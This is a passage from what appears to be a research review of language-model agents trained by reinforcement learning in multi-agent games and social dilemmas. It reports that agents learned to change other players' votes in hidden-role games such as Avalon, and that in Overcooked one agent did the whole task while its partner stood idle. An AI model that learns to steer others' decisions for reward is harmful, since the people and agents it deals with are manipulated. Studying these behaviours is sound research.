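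The models did not learn to play unless they could choose from a menu of larger actions, such as cleaning a particular patch, which a separate program then carried out. Each agent had its own adapter, and in Cleanup the agents learned to divide the work between cleaners and eaters. However, all agents received the same team reward, so none could gain by free-riding, and the training did not account for how the other agents learned. The experiment helps with the difficulty of acting in a larger world but does not address the social dilemma.

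Agents sometimes earned a high team reward without working together. In one layout of Overcooked, a cooking game, one agent learned to do the whole task while its partner stood idle. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, the agents preserved more patches of apples although their reward barely rose. In another approach, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model writes a program that plays the game, so the model itself needs no training.

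Other recent work studies games with more players. *Coopshift* includes public goods games and other group dilemmas that last 200 rounds, but its models have at most 8 billion parameters, the oldest date from 2023, and their weights stay fixed during play. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses repeated public goods games in which players see only how many others cooperated in the last round. Agents in these games cannot respond to a particular defector, so the games would be a demanding test of opponent shaping.

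*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained agents for games such as Avalon, in which players have hidden roles and try to work out who is on their side. The agents learned to change other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect. This is evidence that a language model can learn to influence others' decisions in a group. However, these games are not social dilemmas, and changing a vote is easier than changing what another agent learns.

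None of these 2026 experiments trains language models with an opponent-aware rule, on separate rewards, in a long dilemma with many players.
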